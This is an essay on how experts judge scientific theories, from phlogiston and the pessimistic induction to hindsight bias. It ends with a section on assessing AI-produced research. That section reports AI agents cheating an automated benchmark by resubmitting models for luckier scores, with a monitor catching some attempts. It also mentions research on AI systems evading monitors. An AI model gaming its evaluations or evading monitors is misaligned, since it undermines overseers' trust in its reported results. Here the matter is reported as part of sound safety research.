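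| Hormones protect older women's hearts | 1990–2002 (12) | Yes, at great expense | Two large trials |
| Doctors' hands do not spread childbed fever | 1847–1880 (33) | Yes, by washing them | Bacteriology |
| Continents do not move | 1912–1970 (58) | No | Magnetic surveys and plate tectonics |
| Bacteria do not cause ulcers | 1983–1994 (11) | Yes, with antibiotics | Trials of antibiotics |

Continental drift is the clearest case of a dispute that needed a new kind of test, because nobody could check whether the ocean floor was spreading until ships could map its magnetism. The trials of heart drugs, hormones and antibiotics used a method that was already decades old, but their results were new and experts acted on them quickly. For example, an American panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers about a year after the best trial appeared.

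People continued to accept focal infection theory and Lysenko's farming methods for 29 years after contrary evidence was available. The state backed Lysenko, while supporters of focal infection could always blame failed treatments on infections that surgeons had missed. The design of the heart-drug trial left believers much less room to explain away the results.

New theories replaced phlogiston, caloric and the ether, while new drugs replaced lobotomy. But people can drop a mistaken idea for a rival without finding out that it was mistaken. Most psychiatrists, for example, turned to chlorpromazine before they had good evidence about whether lobotomy worked.

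### Kuhn and Lakatos on the need for a rival

According to the two best-known philosophical accounts of theory change, scientists give up a theory only when they have a rival to replace it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of model solutions from which they learn what to study and what counts as an answer. During this "normal science," when a researcher can't solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the researcher and not the paradigm. Kuhn called persistent failures anomalies. When they multiply or affect something central, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and begin trying alternatives, a period he called a crisis. A revolution occurs when the community moves to a new paradigm, and Kuhn held that scientists never abandon one paradigm without adopting another.

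Kuhn also thought that rival paradigms are incommensurable. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter and use the same words differently, so no neutral argument can force either side to change its mind. He later explained that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but can reasonably weigh them differently. *Freshman Studies Lecture on The Structure of Scientific Revolutions, by Thomas Kuhn* (Stoneking, 2001) emphasises Kuhn's comparison of scientific change with biological evolution. On this view, theories get better at solving puzzles the way species become better adapted, without approaching a fixed goal.

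According to the essay *testing philosophical claims about science*, some case studies of incommensurability show rival scientists failing to understand each other, and others show them understanding each other perfectly well. If Kuhn meant that communication always fails, one counterexample is enough to refute him, such as Cavendish, who set out Lavoisier's theory alongside his own and translated experiments from one into the other.

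Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted to show that scientists can have good reasons for a revolution. He wrote in 1970 about research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. When a prediction fails, scientists protect the core by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it, as Duhem had said they always can. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some come true. It is degenerating if they only accommodate facts that scientists already know. Lakatos held that scientists have refuted a theory T only when they have a rival T′ that meets three conditions:

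1. T′ predicts new facts, which T makes improbable or rules out.
2. T′ explains everything that T successfully explained.
3. Some of the new predictions have come true.

So an experiment cannot refute a theory before a rival exists. Lakatos concluded that scientists often call an experiment "crucial" only long afterwards, once a new research programme has explained the result and the old one has produced only ad hoc explanations. Michelson and Morley's experiment is a good example. They took it as evidence against one version of the ether, and it became famous as the experiment that refuted the ether only after Einstein had proposed a theory that didn't need one.

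The second condition is too strict. Phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained phlogiston, and Lavoisier's chemistry replaced it without explaining the resemblance. Scientists also don't always wait for a rival theory before giving one up. Most supporters of the vortex atom abandoned it years before they had the electron to work on instead.

Medical trials are a bigger exception. The monitoring board of the heart-drug trial needed neither decades of hindsight nor a better theory of sudden death to see that patients on the drugs were dying. A doctor can always stop prescribing a drug, but a physicist who gives up the only theory of light has no way to calculate how light behaves. The trial also had only to test whether the drugs save lives, which requires far fewer auxiliary assumptions than testing a theory of what light is.

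### Arguments that worked without new data

Galileo's argument about falling bodies, in a dialogue of 1638, is probably the best-known example of a purely conceptual criticism. Aristotle had taught that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose that a large stone falls at speed 8 and a small one at speed 4, and someone ties them together. The small stone should hold back the large one, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should fall faster than 8. Writing v(W) for the speed of a body of weight W, the two claims are

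v(W₁ + W₂) < v(W₁), because a slower body holds back a faster one

v(W₁ + W₂) > v(W₁), because heavier bodies fall faster

Both cannot be true. If all bodies fall at the same speed, neither stone holds back the other and the problem disappears.

Galileo's argument is less conclusive than it looks. A follower of Aristotle could have denied that the small stone holds back the large one. Galileo's conclusion also holds exactly only in a vacuum, because in air a heavy ball falls faster than a light one of the same size. But Aristotle's theory faced other challenges. Giovanni Battista Benedetti had published a similar argument in the 1550s, and in 1586 Simon Stevin reported dropping two lead balls, one ten times heavier than the other, which seemed to land together.

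In 1905 Einstein asked what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time. His later illustration used a train. Lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and the two flashes reach a person standing beside the track, halfway between the strikes, at the same moment. That person concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and meets it first. If light travels at the same speed for both observers, the passenger must conclude that the front strike happened first. For a train of length L moving at speed v, the disagreement is about

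vL/c²

where c is the speed of light. For a 300 m train at 30 m/s, this is a tenth of a trillionth of a second, so nobody could have noticed it in ordinary life.

Einstein had evidence, since physicists had repeatedly failed to detect motion through the ether, and he needed no new measurement. He noticed that he and his opponents had both assumed that distant events have a single true order, and he replaced that assumption with a procedure for comparing clocks that anyone could follow. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already discussed setting clocks by light signals, but he kept the ether. Einstein's analysis seems to have persuaded people mainly as part of a theory that did not need Lorentz's extra assumptions.

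In the cases in the table, criticism of this kind was usually not enough to end an error. The vortex atom survived Maxwell's objection about the specific heats of gases, and eugenics survived Punnett's arithmetic, because their supporters found ways around the criticism. Clausius, who also used only existing results, had more success in 1850 because Carnot's admirers could accept his argument without giving up Carnot's limit on engine efficiency.

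A conceptual argument is most persuasive when opponents already accept its premises and would lose more by giving one up than by accepting the conclusion. It is also more persuasive if it is short enough for a critic to check every step. Even an argument that settles nothing can make a later test possible. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) points out that stating a principle formally makes it clearer which theories satisfy it, and therefore what evidence would count for or against it. This is one reason to take conceptual criticism seriously before anyone can do an experiment.

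### Planck's remark about funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". Planck was thinking of his own early struggle over the second law of thermodynamics, but that dispute seems to have lasted little more than ten years, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older than Planck.

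David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the remark in 1978 using the reception of Darwin's theory. They used the written opinions of British scientists to work out when each accepted that species evolve, and compared this with the scientist's age when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Among those who accepted evolution by 1869, age did not predict how soon they did so, but the small minority who still held out were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, which gives the sample as 78 scientists followed until 1869, therefore overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence. Most of the scientists changed their minds within a decade, far too quickly for deaths to explain the shift. The study measured acceptance of evolution, but many biologists doubted natural selection, Darwin's explanation of it, for much longer.

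Older geologists were quicker to accept the idea that continents move. In a study published in 1988, the sociologist Peter Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. Those who adopted the idea by 1963, when most colleagues still thought it absurd, had careers about 19 years longer on average than those who had not. The size of this difference is uncertain because few people adopted the idea early. The difference reversed only after the evidence of 1966 had made the idea respectable. Messeri argued that supporting an unpopular theory is risky and that senior scientists are better able to bear the risk. H. Gilman McCann had found something similar in French chemistry, where Lavoisier's earliest converts were middle-aged friends and younger chemists became more willing to convert only after 1785.

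The death of a leading scientist can change a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields, identified from their recent papers, with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, papers in a subfield by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the rise was about 38%. Most of the growth came from people entering from other fields, who tended not to build on the dead scientist's work.

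This is good evidence that eminent scientists discourage newcomers, though apparently not by controlling money or journals, since very few of them sat on funding panels or edited journals. It is weak evidence for Planck's remark. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers rather than changes of belief, and the subfields were doing ordinary research, not going through a revolution. The newcomers' total output also did not rise, because they had moved from other topics. Planck was talking about old scientists, but the effect came mostly from scientists who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain when older ones died.

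A much larger study of ageing appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the researchers followed 12.5 million scientists and found that their papers became less "disruptive" with age, though better at combining existing ideas. The measure of disruption is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that a revolutionary paper makes earlier work unnecessary to cite.

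Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper scores 0.33 if the calculation involves only three later papers and two of them don't cite its references. They also found that Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries, with over 56% of papers scoring above zero on average, against 26.9% for China, where scientists' careers are about as long. The index probably does not measure the overthrow of theories. The same doubt applies to *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), which used it to argue that scientists who keep changing fields remain innovative for longer. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* used a different measure, based on the words in biomedical papers since 1946, and suggests that younger researchers do try out new ideas more often. But it also found that a young first author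 working with an experienced senior author was the combination most likely to do so.

Past success may matter more than age. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers through the field's shift after 2012 to deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. They measured how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. Researchers who had published more, or who worked in long-established teams, changed direction less. After 2012, each additional 10 points of similarity on a 100-point scale was associated with a citation ranking about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with more papers. The researchers' influence did not clearly decline with age.

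The citation penalty is modest, and in a comparison of matched pairs of researchers it was even smaller and could have been due to chance. Bao and colleagues measured which topics researchers pursued, and a researcher can accept that deep learning works while still writing papers about something else. The older statistical methods were also not false, so researchers who kept using them had not necessarily misjudged anything.

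## How far a list of failed theories supports a general lesson

Readers today know that phlogiston theory and lobotomy failed, so the mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. A selection of famous failures also cannot show how often experts are wrong. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgement, and philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what a list of failed theories can prove.

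### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

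Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every comparison, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

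The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The instruction hardly helped, since the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Historians face much the same task when they try to judge how a theory looked to people at the time.

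Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two later failures. The successful one, a 2021 study of 890 people, found a clear bias of 0.6 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The other has an almost identical summary and may describe the same data. A related experiment from 1977, in which people judged the results of scientific studies, is closer to the history of science. According to FORRT, researchers repeated it successfully with 608 people, though the effect was smaller.

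The change in which facts seem important probably matters more here than the ten points. To someone who knows about oxygen, the extra weight of a calx is the obvious clue and Stahl's recovery of sulphur from acid with charcoal hardly seems worth mentioning, but a chemist in 1760 didn't have that knowledge as a guide. Similarly, a missing mechanism looks like a warning sign if the theory later failed, but like a pedantic objection if it succeeded.

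Historians have long warned against the same mistake. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised writers who divided past figures into those who helped bring about the present and those who stood in its way. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". He also quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who observed in her study of Pearl Harbor that a signal is always crystal clear after the event. Historians need present knowledge to say that phlogiston does not exist, but that knowledge is a poor guide to whether Cavendish reasoned well in 1784.

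*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. For a failed theory, this would mean reading the best case its supporters made before it failed and checking whether its successful rivals had similar faults.

### Laudan's argument from successful but false theories

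The philosophical dispute concerns scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. Many realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Larry Laudan's list of successful but false theories, which includes the ether and caloric, was a reply to this argument. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, reasoned roughly as follows:

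1. A theory can be approximately true only if the main things it describes exist. If there were nothing like genes, no genetic theory could be close to the truth.
2. Many past theories were successful. They explained a wide range of facts and made predictions that came true.
3. The main things that these theories described do not exist.

Therefore, many successful theories were not even approximately true, and success is a poor reason to think that a theory is.

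Laudan named twelve such theories. Besides phlogiston, caloric and two kinds of ether, they included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine and the spontaneous generation of living things. He said he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He also guessed ("I daresay") that for every highly successful past theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories about things that do not. At that ratio, at most one in seven successful theories would be approximately true. But he admitted that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, which he had not made.

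The pessimistic induction extends this argument to the present. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the history of science is full of successful theories that scientists later abandoned, so they will sooner or later abandon today's theories too. This conclusion needs much more evidence than Laudan's attack on the miracle argument, because showing that successful theories usually turn out to be false requires a count, while a few clear examples can show that success does not guarantee truth.

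Kyle Stanford (2003) explains in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that the argument need not assume current science is right in order to show that older theories were wrong. If several successful theories of the same subject contradict one another, at most one of them is true. Physicists have explained light as particles, as waves in an ether, as waves that need no ether, as particles again, and finally through quantum mechanics. At most one of these five theories can be entirely true. But they could still share a good deal of truth, and realists claim only that successful theories are approximately true.

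### What counts as success, and who chose the list

Laudan deliberately used a loose standard of success because, he argued, a strict one would make most of science unsuccessful and leave realists with nothing to explain. But his standard groups the theory of the four humours with Fresnel's theory of light, which correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Many realists count a theory as successful only if it correctly predicted new facts, which removes much of Laudan's list but not the ether or caloric. Realists usually attribute the success of those theories to whatever parts were approximately true, as *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes.

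Laudan also chose his examples because they supported his case. Even a complete list of abandoned theories could mislead if most of them came from a few fields. Suppose nine fields have each had one theory, which is true, while a tenth has had 21 in succession, all false. Scientists have abandoned 20 of the 30 theories, yet nine of the ten they now hold are true. The philosopher Marc Lange raised this problem in 2002. In *How the growth of science ends theory change*, Fahrbach (2011) replies that Laudan's examples come from many sciences, though that does not show how many stable theories he left out.

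### Whether old science is a guide to new science

Fahrbach has a different objection to the list. The number of scientists and the number of papers they publish each year have doubled about every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. If the doubling time is T, the share of all scientific work done in the last t years is

1 − 2^(−t/T)

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, scientists have done seven eighths of it in the last 60 years. Fahrbach estimates that they have done at least 80% of all scientific work since 1950, and that they abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5% of that work. He argues that the best theories, including evolution, the periodic table and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, have been stable since then.

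In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) objects that discounting past failures because most scientific work is recent tacitly privileges the present. If the amount of scientific work doubles steadily, scientists in any period can say that most of it is recent. A physicist in 1890 could have pointed out that seven eighths of all scientific work dated from after 1830, and that the wave theory of light, including the ether, had flourished throughout that time.

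Fahrbach can reply that the amount of testing matters and that theories have been tested far more since 1890. This is a good argument for the periodic table, because almost any chemical reaction could have revealed a fault in it. The argument is weaker where researchers mostly repeat the same kind of test. For example, thousands more measurements of how well a drug suppresses extra heartbeats would not have shown that the drug killed people.

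Fahrbach chose the theories on his list himself, which is the fault he finds in Laudan's list. He also leaves out fundamental physics, which he says needs separate treatment. The belief that continents do not move lasted into the 1960s, well inside his period of stability. Fahrbach accepts that plate tectonics replaced a theory that was arguably successful, so his claim depends on not counting that theory among the best. The claim is hard to test without a standard for "best" that is independent of which theories survived.

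### Random samples from reference books

Moti Mizrahi tried to replace both lists with a random sample. In 2013 he searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. He classed 15% of these as abandoned, or 27% if theories still in dispute are included. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he later drew 40 entries from 1,046 that mentioned a theory, an entity or a posit (something a theory assumes to exist). Scientists still accepted 32 of these, disputed 5 and had abandoned 3: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

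With a sample of 40, the true share of abandoned entries could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not correct any bias in the choice of books. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) points out that three of the four works used in 2013 describe current science, where discarded theories are less likely to appear. Suppose that scientists once accepted 100 theories and later abandoned half. If a dictionary includes 90% of the surviving theories and 10% of the abandoned ones, it will have 45 surviving theories and 5 abandoned ones, so a random sample of its entries will suggest that scientists abandoned only 10%.

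Mizrahi replies that the dictionaries do have entries on phlogiston and caloric. But those are among the most famous failures in science, and the dictionaries may still omit hundreds of forgotten ones. Many of the accepted entries, including "cell", "oxidation" and "molecule", are also not the kind of theory in dispute, because deciding whether cells exist, for example, doesn't require a theory of scientific knowledge.

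### Whether the old theories were really successful

*Scientific Realism and the Criteria for Theory-Choice* (McAllister, 1993) denies that the theories on Laudan's list were successful in the sense that matters. It defines a theory's observational success as the share of its claims that are true of all observable phenomena, past and future. Nobody can measure that directly, so scientists rely on signs of it, such as simplicity or agreement with known data, and learn only gradually which signs are reliable. Agreement with the Bible once counted in a theory's favour, and until the 1920s physicists expected any true theory to be deterministic. On this view, phlogiston impressed eighteenth-century chemists by standards only weakly connected with success, so its failure does not show that truly successful theories are often false.

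This claim is milder than saying that scientists chose theories for reasons unrelated to truth, such as beauty or morality. McAllister considers that possibility but rejects it as too damaging to realism.

His argument may protect the link between success and truth, but it does so by making success something experts cannot observe. They still have to rely on signs of success, which can mislead them, as the failures on Laudan's list show. It is also unclear whether standards improved as he suggests. He proposes that chemists might have turned against phlogiston because they stopped accepting substances that were impalpable or had negative weight. Yet Lavoisier's system included caloric, which was weightless. Physicists also believed in the ether partly because it led to correct new predictions, which scientists still consider one of the best signs that a theory is true.

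### Alternatives nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford changed the argument by asking how scientists reach their theories. They often list the explanations they can think of, eliminate all but one and accept the one that is left. This works only if the true explanation is on the list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that were accepted later, even though the evidence of their own time supported those theories equally well, and that scientists today are probably missing such theories too. His main examples were nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs, and did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

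If the probability that the true theory is among those considered is q, even flawless elimination cannot make the surviving theory more likely to be true than q, because finding fault with the other candidates does not raise q. Duhem made this objection to crucial experiments, and the historical record adds evidence for it.

Michael Devitt replies that scientific methods have improved, so past failures of imagination are a poor guide to present ones. Anjan Chakravartty argues that a good answer to the pessimistic induction would also answer Stanford. If the parts of a theory that produced its success survive in the next one, it matters less that nobody foresaw the rest. Stanford also directs his argument only at beliefs that scientists reach by elimination, so it does not apply to the result of the heart-drug trial, which did not depend on a list of candidate theories.

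The argument fits some of these errors much better than others. Kelvin could not have compared vortex atoms with quantum theory, and chemists before Lavoisier had no developed theory of oxygen. But supporters of caloric knew the view that heat is motion, American geologists had read Wegener, and anyone could have suggested that Cotton's patients were recovering naturally. By Stanford's own account, nineteenth-century physicists considered whether light needed a mechanical medium and decided that it did. In these cases the right idea was available and the experts misjudged it, so more imagination would not have been enough to prevent the error.

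### The numbers that a list of failures cannot supply

How far to trust an accepted theory depends on three numbers. Let p be the base rate, the share of all theories under consideration that are true. Let h be the share of true theories that experts accept, and f the share of false ones that they accept. Then

share of accepted theories that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose experts consider 1,000 theories, of which 100 are true (p = 0.1). If they accept 90% of the true theories (h = 0.9) and 10% of the false ones (f = 0.1), they accept 90 true theories and 90 false ones. Only half of the theories they accept are true, even though they judge 90% of all the theories correctly.

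A historian who found every false theory that the experts accepted would have a list of 90. The same list could come from very different communities:

| Theories considered | p | h | f | False theories accepted | True theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,800 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 810 | 90% |
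| 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 900 | 91% |
| 200 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The experts in the last row do no better than a coin toss, while those in the fourth row almost never accept a false theory. The list gives only the product of f and the number of false theories considered. Since nobody knows that number, we can't work out p, h or f from the list.

Adding correct theories that experts rejected, such as continental drift, helps only a little, because it supplies a second count (the number of true theories multiplied by 1 − h) when there are four unknowns. Laudan's guess, Mizrahi's samples and the surveys of medical reversals concern only the last column, and many combinations of p, h and f give the same value there.

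The cases are better evidence about how errors happen. Comparisons within a case, such as the one between British and German opinion of vortex atoms, can be especially informative because they hold some things constant.

### What a fair sample would need

To estimate all three numbers, researchers would have to choose theories by their standing at the time, without regard to what happened later. They might take every theory that the leading textbooks and reviews of 1900 discussed seriously, record what experts then thought of each, and only afterwards decide which were true. Each theory would go into one of four boxes:

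| Experts' view in 1900 | Now considered largely true | Now considered false |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accepted | Matter consists of atoms; microbes cause many infectious diseases | Light needs an ether |
| Mostly doubted | Natural selection is the main cause of adaptation | Microbes arise spontaneously in broth |

A list of failures covers only the wrong theories that experts accepted. Correct theories matter just as much, and experts doubted some of them for a long time. The physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald rejected atoms at the end of the nineteenth century, and Ostwald accepted them only around 1909, after experiments on the jiggling of tiny particles in liquids. Many biologists doubted natural selection until the 1930s. Leaving out correct theories would make experts look worse at recognising the truth than they are if they had accepted the missing theories, or hide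 how often they missed it if they had doubted them.

To avoid hindsight bias, the people who record a theory's standing should not know whether it turned out to be true. That is impossible for famous theories such as the ether, so most of the sample would have to be obscure. Researchers would also need to search letters, refereeing reports and rejected papers, since an idea that experts dismissed at once may never have reached a textbook. To learn how well experts judge theories without decisive tests, they should include only theories that nobody could decisively test at the time. About 100 accepted theories would be enough to estimate, to within roughly 10 percentage points, what share are true.

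Even this sample would leave out theories that are still untestable, because researchers can mark a theory as true or false only if somebody eventually settled the question. Choosing an earlier year leaves more time for tests, but it also makes the sample more open to Fahrbach's objection that old science is a poor guide to new science.

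## How well experts now judge AI-produced research

Historians may need decades to find out which theories from a given year were true. Since 2025, several groups have instead measured how well experts and AI models judge new research, much of it written by AI. Errors are easiest to catch in mathematics, where a reader or a computer can check every step.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI had been less open about a set of ten results in August, when the software developer Willison (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems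 the model had attempted without success. As with a list of failed theories, a list of solved problems is little evidence of reliability unless we know how many attempts it came from.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). So OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within three days. Mathematicians could not have read most of the 722 closely in that time, so the true share with errors may be higher.

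Willison noted that OpenAI had released the ten August results with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. With a Lean proof, a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. Without one, an expert has to follow the whole argument. A voluntary group of professional mathematicians, which wants mathematics to remain centred on human understanding, complained that nobody had asked for the October manuscripts. 金融界 reports that the group called the release a display of power.

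### Experiments on measurable failures

When AI systems produce experimental research, people can often test the result without judging the idea behind it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent described a training method in a short paper before it had any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

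The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 80%, 50% and 20% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks therefore gets 43%, and a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero. This makes it hard to succeed by doing very well on a single test.

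In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the best methods achieved between 26% of the possible improvement, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. This suggests that even experienced researchers have trouble predicting which training method will work.

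Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers in two ways. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent had exploited this variation by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

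Chen and colleagues made their claims more cautious between versions of the paper. They first claimed in the title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and wrote in the text that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. This is more accurate because the benchmarks are surrogate endpoints, which stand in for how a model behaves in ordinary use. A method could improve a surrogate while doing unmeasured harm, as the heart drugs did. Chen and colleagues checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

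### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing before there are any results. *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, reported how often AI safety researchers agree about this. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system trying to evade a monitor benefits from observing side effects such as delays.

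Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each group of three proposals and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preference between two proposals and checked how often the researchers in the other pair shared it. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so agreement between them could not come from one person persuading another. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

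| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The paper mainly compares this with the 68% agreement for confident judgements after discussion, but the table shows that discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for the confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. With so few, chance alone could easily move the figure by ten points. Still, the rise is some evidence that researchers who feel sure after discussing a proposal are responding to something that others notice too.

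For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart, and they used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, most of them comparing answers to different questions. Other researchers agreed with the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time. Because these were the clearest cases, 77% is far too high an estimate of how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

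### Agreement and accuracy

Baig and colleagues describe 77% as the estimated accuracy of expert researchers, but it is a rate of agreement, because nobody carried out the projects to find out which were better. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. So researchers who disagree almost half the time can still have some judgement.

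The calculation fails if researchers make the same mistakes. For example, if each of them prefers the more polished proposal 87% of the time, and polish is unrelated to quality, any two will still agree 77% of the time, but each will be right only half the time. All ten raters came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share preferences, as the British admirers of vortex atoms did.

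The recorded discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or better preparation could fix these problems. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which an experiment would not settle.

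All the proposals were for empirical research, so someone could in principle carry them out and see which produced useful results. That would show how accurate the researchers' judgments were, as well as how often they agreed. There is no similar way to check proposals for conceptual research, and the study provides no evidence on whether researchers would agree about those more or less often.

AI models did worse than people. Claude Fable 5 matched the preferred choice in 60% of pairs, and the other models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. With less time to reason, Fable 5 scored 48%. One problem was that models favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question,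 but there were only 18 such pairs.

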